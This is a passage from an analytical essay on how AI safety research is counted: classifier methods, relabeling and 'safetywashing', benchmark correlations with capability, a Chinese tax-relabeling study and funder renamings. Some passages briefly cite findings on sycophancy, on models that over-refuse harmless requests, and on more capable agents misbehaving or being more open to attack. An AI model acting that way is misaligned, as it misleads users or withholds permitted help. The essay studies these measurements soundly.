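| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, excludes bias | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 papers (2.8%), plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
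| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | A map of research grouped by citations | Keywords, then manual checks | 15,197 papers in eight groups |

### How the classifiers decide

ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This broad definition includes research on bias and some work on governance. It excludes studies that count safety papers, such as those in the table, and most research on privacy.

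To apply the definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and decided whether each was about safety. Other researchers independently judged 256 of these articles and agreed with the staff only 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords or similar patterns. Software combined the rules into provisional labels for a larger set of articles, and ETO trained the final classifier on these labels. Compared with the staff's decisions, the classifier had 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall.

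It is unclear how well these scores apply to AI research as a whole. ETO drew some of the test articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, and its published scores imply that about three in ten of them were about safety, compared with about one in fifty in AI research generally. Precision tends to fall as safety papers become rarer, for the reason given in the first section, though many of the unrelated papers in the wider literature are also easier to reject.

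Silva and Oduro, like the tracker's makers, gave a language model written definitions instead of training a classifier on examples. From the title and abstract alone, the model assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or everything else. Silva and Oduro chose a language model over keywords because words such as "alignment" have unrelated meanings.

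Silva and Oduro classified papers in two stages. In the first, they told the model to keep a paper as safety or ethics whenever the classification was uncertain. In the second, a related model read every paper that had been kept, with longer instructions, and scored whether safety or ethics was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. They dropped the papers where it was a side note, which reduced the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. The tracker's makers also scored how central safety was to each paper, on a seven-point scale, but counted every paper in the class regardless of its score.

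Roytburg and Miller began with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. On papers they had already labeled, the safety list matched 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review each match, which cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. Finally, they used the keywords again to classify each paper as purely about safety, purely about ethics or mixed. A safety paper that used the word "transparency", which is on the ethics list, would count as mixed.

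These choices matter most for subjects near the edge of the field.

| Subject | ETO | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (models that keep working under attack or in new conditions) | Safety | Partly safety, partly reliability | Safety for language models and agents; reliability for narrow image models | Safety |
| Explainability | Safety | Separate class, though interpretability is safety | Safety if it gives general insight into how models work; otherwise ethics or reliability | Safety |
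| Social bias | Safety | Ethics | Usually ethics | Ethics |

Silva and Oduro kept reliability separate partly so that general improvements in performance would not count as safety. Counting reliability as safety is also defensible, because older research agendas treated robustness as a central part of AI safety.

### Publication year as a clue

Some of ETO's 83 rules depend on an article's publication year, which ETO lists among the clues it thought would help distinguish safety research from unrelated work. This is reasonable for identifying safety papers, since a recent AI paper may well be more likely to concern safety than an old one. But it is circular for measuring a trend, because ETO would be building part of the growth it later reports into the classifier.

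If year-based rules led the classifier to detect 70% of safety papers from 2018 and 85% of those from 2023 (invented numbers), ETO's reported growth of 312% would correspond to real growth of about 239%. ETO doesn't say which years the rules favored, how much the rules mattered, or whether the final classifier uses the year directly. Even if it doesn't, it could have learned to favor words typical of recent papers, because the year-based rules helped produce its training labels. Publishing precision and recall separately for each year would show how big the problem is.

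Relabeling probably doesn't explain most of the growth. Between 2020 and 2023, the tracker's count rose about fourfold and Silva and Oduro's rose nearly fivefold. Both counts were based on titles and abstracts alone. ETO's count rose about fourfold over five years.

### The weakest label

Of these classifiers, Silva and Oduro's had the most thorough published validation. They repeated both stages on samples of papers with another company's model, Google's Gemma 4, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 for the first-stage decision to keep a paper as safety or ethics, but only 0.46 for the second-stage decision on whether the subject was more than a side note.

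The two models agreed on 85% of papers, which is better than their kappa of 0.46 might suggest. The kappa is low because 77% of papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Judging from these figures, Gemma passed about nine in ten papers, so the models disagreed mostly because Gemma was more lenient. One of the study's authors reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the stricter model in 29. This is reassuring, although the reviewer used the same definitions as the models.

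The headline growth rate, however, depends heavily on the second stage, whose label is the least reliable in the study. Silva and Oduro report that this stage lowered the safety share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, and conclude that the lenient first stage did not create the trend. The share does rise with or without the second stage, but subtracting 1.5 points matters far more when the share is small. The share rose thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, but without the second stage it would have risen fourfold, from about 2.0% to 7.9%.

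Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of the language model's decisions. This seems to be the plain rate of agreement, without the correction for chance, because they also report that the two people agreed on 111 decisions, and 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925. The tracker's makers published the model's reasoning for each paper so readers can check it, but did not report a comparison with human judgments.

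### Differences of definition and of corpus

The 2% and 8.3% figures differ partly because ETO's data end in 2023, before most of the growth in the conference counts. Up to 2023, safety papers made up about 0.9% of the papers in both the tracker and Silva and Oduro's study. ETO's share for roughly the same years is about twice as high, even though its headline figure is far lower than theirs.

ETO's share is also an average over six years, five of which appear in both editions, so a steady 2% is weak evidence that safety kept a constant share of AI research. Safety's share could have risen sharply in 2023 without changing the rounded average much.

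It is hard to say how much of the remaining twofold difference comes from ETO's broader definition, because ETO also searches a different body of work, with AI articles from every discipline, including medicine and pharmacology. These articles are probably less often about safety than papers at machine learning conferences. If so, the broader definition must account for more than a twofold difference.

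The best way to isolate the effect of a definition is to apply two definitions to the same papers. Silva and Oduro did this with 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's data. They agreed closely about ethics, with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in the same class. The 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety went in several directions:

| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
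|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Only about a quarter of the papers were safety papers under both definitions. Silva and Oduro explain that Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. They also say that many of the papers they moved to general machine learning use safety words in another sense, such as "conservative" in reinforcement learning.

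From 2020 to 2025, purely safety papers make up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's corpus, and safety papers make up 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's. These percentages describe largely different research, so their similarity does not confirm either one.

Toner and Acharya's count shows how much the totals depend on whether robustness is included. Their largest group has 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a slightly altered photograph. That group alone has about twice as many papers as Silva and Oduro's entire safety class. Most of the classic work in it concerns images, and Silva and Oduro would usually file such work under reliability.

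Changes in the corpus can be equally misleading. Roytburg and Miller's data lack the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which supplied 43% of Silva and Oduro's papers for that year. A yearly count based on Roytburg and Miller's data would probably seem to show safety research slowing in 2025.

ETO's two editions also appear to differ in more than the years they cover. The share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30%, although the editions have five years in common. If the data for those years had stayed the same, the American share for 2023 alone would have had to drop to roughly 15%. A revision of the data is a more plausible explanation, so reading the drop as a decline in American safety research would be a mistake. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes improvements to its information on authors' organizations and countries, and ETO's change log records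 a major data update in November 2023. Toner and Acharya had a more extreme version of this problem, because CSET regrouped its map of research between their analysis and its publication. The groups they had analyzed no longer existed in their original form, so they listed the closest match for each.

### Two counts that agree

The tracker and Silva and Oduro's study give remarkably similar results.

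| Safety share of accepted papers | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The two counts have a lot in common, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Their four classes have nearly identical names, including the unusual label "frontier & misalignment" for safety. Silva and Oduro's 19 categories of safety research include all 17 of the tracker's. Silva and Oduro say that they adapted theirs from published research agendas, and the tracker's makers may have used the same ones. Both teams used models from DeepSeek's Flash series, V4 for the tracker and V4.1 for the later study.

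The two teams also read many of the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS account for 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus, and the teams' totals for these conferences match exactly for 2020, 2022 and 2023.

The agreement mainly shows that the method is repeatable. If the shared definition leaves out a kind of research that many people would call safety, neither count will include it. Silva and Oduro's test with Gemma makes it less likely that the trend depends on a quirk of DeepSeek's models, since the two models gave 95% of papers the same class. But Gemma received the same definitions, so the test can't detect problems with them.

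The two counts also differ in their mix of research areas, which the totals don't show. According to the tracker's makers, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's data for 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about interpretability or monitoring. Over all years, adversarial robustness makes up 13% of the tracker's safety papers and 6% of Silva and Oduro's. For the early years, when both teams found only a few dozen papers a year, the similar totals may be partly a coincidence.

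### A collapse that barely happened

The number of papers on agent foundations, the theoretical work that Arb's reviewers moved in and out of their "graveyard", hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, although Silva and Oduro write that this work almost disappeared. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282.

| Agent foundations | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
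|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% | –96% |
| Number of papers | 6 | 8 | +33% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% | –54% |

The four years in between had 23 papers, or about six a year. It is more accurate to say that a very small subject stayed about the same size while other safety research grew enormously. With numbers this small, even the increase from six to eight could easily be due to chance. The conference counts also all leave out forums and preprints, where a lot of theoretical safety research appears.

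Interpretability and monitoring, counted as one category, fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of safety papers, even though the number of papers in the category rose from 19 to about 417. Anyone who saw only the shares might conclude that researchers were losing interest in how models work.

Neither taxonomy has a category for research on model character, so their counts can't show whether the field has moved toward it. A paper on training a model's personality would probably go under "alignment training", along with many other ways of adjusting a model's behavior. A paper that looks for traits in a model's internal activity would probably go under "interpretability". Persona-framed work could therefore make both categories grow, and readers couldn't tell from the published totals. Both taxonomies do have a category for AI welfare, which contains two papers in the tracker and one in Silva and Oduro's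 study.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Both conference counts of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, rising from 101 to 370 in the tracker and from 160 to 580 in Silva and Oduro's study. The conferences themselves grew by only about 35%. If safety papers had kept their 2023 share of all papers, the tracker's 2024 count would have been about 136.

ETO also reports an especially big jump, but dates it to 2023. The dates are easy to reconcile because ETO includes preprints and uses the earliest year when its sources give several for the same article. A paper posted online in late 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024 would therefore fall in different years in the two counts.

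Changes in the categories can't have caused the jump in the conference counts, because each team used the same definitions for every year. But the classifiers depend on how authors describe their work, so relabeling by authors could have contributed.

The subjects of the new papers suggest that much of the growth was real. In Silva and Oduro's data, papers on attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18% of safety research in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from about 6 papers to about 770. Many of the later papers concern chatbots. Research on getting around ChatGPT's safeguards could not have been published under another name in 2020, because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

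Researchers can continue old work on a new subject. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on fooling a narrow image classifier counts as reliability, while a paper on fooling a chatbot counts as safety. A researcher who switched from images to chatbots would therefore begin to appear in the safety count, even if the question was much the same. By the five checks, the people would be unchanged, the methods partly changed and the outputs new. If the people behind Toner and Acharya's 4,406 papers on adversarial examples had written 220 papers about attacks on language models in 2024, those papers would account for half of that year's increase. The 220 is hypothetical, because nobody has counted how many researchers made the switch.

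Authors may also have changed how they introduce their papers. Silva and Oduro's second stage removed about three quarters of the possible safety papers in 2020 but only about a fifth in 2025. They interpret this as a sign that safety research became "more committed". It could also mean that authors learned to mention safety in the first lines of an abstract instead of at the end. Silva and Oduro's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

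Recent definitions could also make the early totals too low. Silva and Oduro define safety in terms of highly capable systems, loss of control and help with dangerous weapons, which were less common subjects in 2020. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, included safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without doing damage, as Roytburg and Miller recount. Someone following that agenda in 2020 might have considered safe exploration central to AI safety, but a classifier using the newer definition could put it under general machine learning. The later growth would then look larger than it was.

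The tracker provides some of the best evidence on who produced the growth. Its makers searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They found a connection for 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026, so the number without a known connection rose from 4 to 804. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to account for this rise.

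These figures show that most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organizations. They don't show whether those people started new research or redescribed what they were already doing, because either would add papers from outside the list. Even a university group that had studied robustness for a decade would count as outside if it was not on the list.

The number of connected papers rose thirtyfold, and at least part of that growth is likely to be real, because organizations already devoted to AI safety had little reason to relabel their work as safety. However, some of the 150 papers are connected only by a grant, and grants can encourage relabeling.

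None of these studies directly tests how much of the jump came from relabeling. A study could do this by collecting abstracts from researchers who published both before and after 2023, removing words such as "safety" and "alignment", and asking readers who don't know the dates whether the later work uses different methods on different problems. If readers often couldn't tell the difference for papers that had moved into the safety class, relabeling would explain a substantial part of the jump.

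## Safetywashing: when other work is presented as safety work

Some of the researchers who entered the safety counts after 2023 may just have redescribed older work as safety work. Critics call this "safetywashing", a word they also use when a company exaggerates how careful it is or a developer reports an improvement in a model's general ability as an improvement in its safety. Researchers have tested how closely safety scores follow general ability. Nobody has measured how often AI researchers relabel ordinary work to gain money or credit, but economists have measured relabeling among Chinese companies seeking a tax cut.

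### The word and its three meanings

Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in a LessWrong post of the same name on 1 July, modeling it on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. He expected that as alignment research attracted more money and talent, more people would have a reason to pass off unrelated projects as alignment work, and he thought this had already begun. His example was a company that planned to train AI models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", although he said he knew its plans only from its website. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had already been using the word in 2018.

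*beware safety washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, focuses on companies. It defines safety washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. Possible tactics include choosing a convenient approach to safety, and publicizing a safety team while giving it little power.

A reader objected that people can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so "safetywashing" could become a "bludgeon" against anyone who prefers a different approach. The post's author accepted the point. The same reader described a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction weak and works on the dangers of existing systems. That researcher can honestly claim to be making AI safer, but could still be accused of safetywashing.

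The three meanings affect trend series differently. If a company overstates its care, a count of safety teams or public commitments will exaggerate what the company does. OpenAI's critics make a similar charge about the computing power it promised to the Superalignment team, and Wilfley and colleagues make a closely related one about ethics-washing. If a developer reports a capability gain as a safety gain, people will overestimate how much safer models have become, even if the count of safety papers is right. If researchers label ordinary research as safety research, the count of papers will be wrong. This is relabeling in the strict sense, and it raises f in the formula from the first section, the share of other work that carries the label.

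A company that overstates its care probably knows it, but a researcher can mislabel a project or misread a test score in good faith.

### Measuring capability in safety scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure safetywashing in the sense of presenting capability work as safety work. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, was released in July and presented at NeurIPS that year. They wanted to know whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models' safety, mostly measure general ability.

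They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

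capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen-1.5 model scored –7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues collected the same models' results on safety benchmarks, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores, which is 100% if both rank the models in the same order, –100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

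| Subject | Above 40% | Below 40% or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | None |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) –49.9%, sycophancy –66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ with clear context 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | BBQ with ambiguous context –37.3%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | None |
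| Scalable oversight | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% | None |
| Calibration of language models | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
| Attacks on language models | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Human-written jailbreaks –31.4%, TAP –42.8%, GCG –28.4% |
| Attacks on image models | ImageNet-A 97.9% | PGD –41.8% |
| Knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | None | Biology –87.5%, chemistry –81.1%, cybersecurity –86.0% |

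For calibration and image models, the comparison is with accuracy on a single benchmark instead of the capabilities score.

Thirteen of the 26 entries are above 40%, which fits the study's conclusion that "around half" of safety benchmarks closely follow general ability. That proportion depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues left out areas such as transparency because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. For most of the high entries, the correlation with the computing power used in training was about as strong, so a developer could probably raise many of these safety scores just by training a larger model.

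The high scores come mainly from tests of knowledge and accuracy. ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations, and more capable models recognize more of them. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, gets worse as models become more capable. The weapons test counts correct answers against a model, so its strong negative correlation is unsurprising, and a developer could improve that score by releasing a weaker model.

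Whether a model appears better calibrated can depend on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second term, p(1 – p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. Reporting this difference as better calibration would present greater accuracy as a safety gain.

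Ren and colleagues connect such mistakes to the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. They give BBQ, a test of bias, as a real example of a mislabeled benchmark. BBQ includes questions with clear context as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric.

The entries near the 40% line are uncertain. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 33% would be compatible with a true value from about –5% to 65%. Several models come from the same developers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The very high and strongly negative entries are much more certain.

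### Properties that improve with scale

A property can improve as models get larger and still matter for safety. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is less likely to harm its users, whatever caused the improvement.

Ren and colleagues reply that researchers should consider what would happen without their help. If truthfulness improves with general ability, developers will get more of it by building more capable models, and safety researchers could do more good by working on problems that will persist. They add that overall risk may still rise, because the same improvement in ability can make a model more useful to someone building a weapon.

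This is a good argument about how to divide up research effort, but it doesn't show that a gain in truthfulness isn't a safety gain. Successful safety research can also produce a high correlation. Ren and colleagues say that a technique succeeds if it makes a safety property improve along with scale. If every developer adopted such a technique, the benchmark for that property would correlate strongly with capability and look open to safetywashing. Developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, and a comparison of finished models can't separate the effects of the two.

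Their criticism of scalable oversight has a similar weakness. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, intended partly for experiments on getting reliable answers from systems that know more than their supervisors. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but an oversight experiment could test a supervision method fairly by keeping the same model and changing only the method. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can control for capability in this way, but argue that the norms for doing so have been weak. They say robustness researchers had earlier moved from metrics that controlled for capability to metrics that didn't.

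### Later studies

Research in 2025 and 2026 supports the idea of a general capability score but complicates its link with safety. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects to principal component analysis because it isn't a testable model of the data. The method always produces a first component, so finding one doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability.

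Studies of how models behave have mostly found a weak link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination toward dangerous conduct, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave.

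*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that a simple correlation can mislead. It tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of –0.47 between general ability and attack success rate, so more capable models seemed safer. After removing the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation was –0.03.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents and found that how closely a safety test tracks capability can depend on the metric and the models tested. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 under a metric that weights safe and unsafe records equally, but 0.16 under one that measures only how many safe records a model correctly recognizes. The second correlation was 0.85 with nine models and fell to 0.16 with twenty.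 A panel of 26 models, like the one in the 2024 study, is therefore too small to make moderate correlations reliable.

The later studies also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labeled with the same capability rank models similarly, while those labeled with the same safety concept don't. Good tests can disagree in this way because a safety concept can have several parts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. One was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

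When safety benchmarks disagree, a developer can choose a flattering score. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had the best result of 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognizing safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and it counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so Llama-3.1-8B may have done well partly because it is a weak model.

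None of this work updates the "around half" figure, which describes models from 2024 and earlier. The findings support the narrower conclusion that tests of knowledge and accuracy are poor evidence of safety progress beyond general progress, and that tests of behavior need to be checked one at a time.

### Who gains from the word

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: the reputation of safety teams and researchers, corporate public relations, and competition for grants. They don't measure any of the three, and the other evidence for these causes is uneven.

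Companies gain from appearing responsible, especially when regulators are watching. Google DeepMind's use of the BBQ questions fits this incentive, but Ren and colleagues themselves describe it as a mistake, and someone could easily pick a familiar benchmark without reading about its limits. Saying that the company meant to mislead would be an inference.

Academics can gain recognition by joining a growing field. Established safety researchers may not even need to change their wording because, according to Ren and colleagues, people often treat a paper as safety research based on who wrote it. This could affect Arb's yearly review, which searches for papers partly by author. The growing emphasis on safety in abstracts is consistent with academics seeking recognition, but doesn't prove that they are.

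For grant applicants, the best evidence is the comparison of project titles and article titles in e-research, which comes from outside AI and doesn't test motive. Making applicants justify their claims could have side effects. Dan Hendrycks, who later contributed the idea for the 2024 study, recommended in a reply to Scholl a questionnaire in which authors explain how their paper reduces the risk of human extinction. Another reader expected authors to treat it as a formality, and feared that it would make researchers with nothing to say about safety start talking about it. If that happened, a full-text search for "safety" would find more papers after the questionnaire was introduced, even if nobody had changed their research topic.

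The argument that funders have an incentive to label other work as safety work is mostly theoretical. A foundation that has promised to spend a certain sum on AI safety could reach it sooner by counting related work, but this is not evidence that any funder has deliberately broadened its definition of AI safety.

In some places, researchers have a reason to avoid the word "safety". People who distrust technology companies may hear it as a polite term for censorship, and US instructions on wording have pressured some researchers more directly. Others may drop the word to be clearer. *beware safety washing* recommends more specific terms, such as "existential safety" for work on threats to humanity's survival. A search for the exact phrase "AI safety" would miss a paper on "AI existential safety", so researchers who followed this advice could seem to have left the field. Incentives to use the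 word and to avoid it can exist at the same time, so its count could stay flat even if many researchers were adopting it and many others were dropping it.

### Relabeling for a tax cut in China

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of the research and development (R&D) spending that firms reported was actually other spending. Under China's InnoCom program, approved high-tech firms pay 15% corporate income tax, compared with a standard rate of 33% before a 2008 reform and 25% after it. To qualify, a firm had to report R&D spending above a fixed share of its sales. The threshold was 5% before the reform, and afterwards 6% for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large ones. Firms just below the threshold therefore had a strong reason to report slightly more R&D.

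Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Unusually many firms reported R&D at or just above the threshold for their own size, with no similar cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster at 3% only after the reform removed their advantage. In 2011 the tax cut raised reported R&D by about 25% among large firms near the threshold.

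The increase could still have been real research, so Chen and colleagues checked whether firms had relabeled other expenses as R&D. Chinese accounting rules treat R&D as part of administrative expenses, along with items such as office salaries and business travel. If a firm calls some office salaries R&D, its other administrative expenses fall. Non-R&D administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report. The researchers found no sign that firms had understated their sales to raise their R&D share.

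Firms chose whether to seek the tax cut, so the drop alone does not measure relabeling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving and the benefits of real research against the cost of research and the risk of punishment for relabeling. They fitted it to data on large firms, which did more than 80% of the R&D. They estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. An average firm that reported 3% of its sales as R&D would therefore have spent about 2.3% on real research. In the model, firms relabel only to reach the threshold, so the estimate seems to describe firms that did so, not all Chinese R&D.

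Some of the drop in other expenses may have been genuine if, for instance, firms shifted resources into research or kept more careful accounts. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and most of their estimates hardly changed. They also found that the tax cut led firms to do more real research as well as relabel expenses, with real research rising by 16.4% for the median firm that responded.

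AI safety has no comparable estimate because its records lack the features that made this one possible. When a Chinese firm reclassifies spending as R&D, another line in its accounts has to fall. A robustness paper can also count as a safety paper, so the safety count can rise without any other count falling. No rule gives a laboratory a large reward once, say, 5% of its papers are about safety, so there is no threshold at which to look for a cluster. Tax officials can check R&D claims against the program's rules, while AI researchers disagree about what counts as safety. Correlations between benchmarks can't provide such an estimate because they don't show why researchers chose a label.

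A grant program could give a better measure of relabeling if it opened to some researchers a year before others and collected a full list of both groups' projects, sorted by method. If the first group then reported more safety projects than the second, but the mix of methods didn't change in either group, that would be good evidence of relabeling. The Chinese figure of 24% can't replace such a study, because the rewards and the risk of punishment are too different.

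## Funders and government institutes that changed their names

Measuring how a grant program affects labels requires a funder whose records stay comparable from year to year. Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI safety research since 2015, reorganized its public list of grants when it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Earlier that year, the British and American governments had both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. All three organizations continued to operate, but they differ considerably in what changed besides the name.

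### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

*The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons why Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. For most of its history the organization had worked mainly for one foundation, Cari Tuna and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures. By 2025 it was also working with other donors and wanted a name that reflected this. "Open" had also become less accurate. It had referred partly to the organization's habit of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which became impractical as it grew. A forum version of the announcement, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, adds that some journalists had thought the organization was part of OpenAI.

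None of these reasons concerns AI safety, and for the funder as a whole the new name was a relabeling. The organization said its mission and its approach to choosing causes would stay the same, and that it expected the partnership with Good Ventures to grow.

Ozzie, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reported hearing that in mid-2025 the funder had removed or restructured its team for comparing global catastrophic risks. The team's former leader confirmed in a reply that it had wound down. There seems to have been no public announcement, so an outsider who noticed after November that the team was gone could easily attribute this to the rebranding.

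Coefficient Giving also directs a growing amount of money from donors other than Good Ventures. It reports directing over $100 million from them in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). These sums cover all its causes, including global health and farm animals. If a donor who already supports AI safety starts giving through Coefficient Giving instead, the funder's total will rise without any increase in the field's total funding.

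### New categories for old grants

The new name probably matters less for trend series than the changes to the grant categories. Open Philanthropy's programs became funds that other donors can join, and each fund now has its own list of grants in place of one central database. The AI program, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", became the "Navigating Transformative AI" fund. Open Philanthropy had already used the phrase "transformative AI" before the renaming, in a call for applications titled *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. Coefficient Giving kept the call with the same title and much the same text.

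But the new fund covers more than the old program did. Open Philanthropy had a separate program, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which paid for training and community building related to AI and other dangers. Coefficient Giving divided that program's work between the AI fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. This boundary change is unusually well documented because the funder itself said in its forum announcement that the team's members, structure and work all stayed the same.

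A November 2025 copy of Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which kept the old categories, suggests how much this could matter. The first 20 grants listed date from May and June 2025. Nine are in the AI category and total $12.3 million. Another three, for training in AI safety, are under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and total about $27 million. Including them would more than triple the AI total, to about $39 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from one $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety and governance, so other months would probably show a smaller effect. But if someone used the old AI category for 2025 and the new fund for 2026, similar training grants could produce a large rise without any change in what the funder supported.

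Coefficient Giving also seems to have moved at least some past grants into the new categories. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* reproduces the entry for a $1,240,840 grant to a research training program and labels it "Navigating Transformative AI", but the entry's own text places the grant in the old focus area for building a community around catastrophic risks. The label comes from a third-party copy, but it fits Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, which says each fund's database includes the "vast majority" of grants the fund has made "throughout its history". The page for Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund gives a total of more than 570 grants, most of which must predate the fund's name if the fund's history includes the old program.

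Recategorizing old grants makes a trend series more consistent, but adding 2026 figures to a spreadsheet saved in 2024 can mix old and new categories. Counting entries can also understate the number of grants, because Coefficient Giving sometimes groups similar grants together, as in the entry for the training program, which covers three.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, accounts for the program's split by using the public grants of both new funds. This includes the second fund's AI training grants, but it can also include grants for work on other risks. It still leaves out grants that the funder has not made public.

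### Technical research, governance and field-building

The old categories can't show whether the funder moved from technical research toward governance or field-building (training people and helping organizations grow), because all three share one focus area. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the old downloadable database, lists only each grant's title, organization, focus area, amount and date. In 2025, the shared focus area included $1 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $584,108 for a Carnegie Mellon project on making models forget what they have learned, and $140,382 for training camps run by ML4Good.

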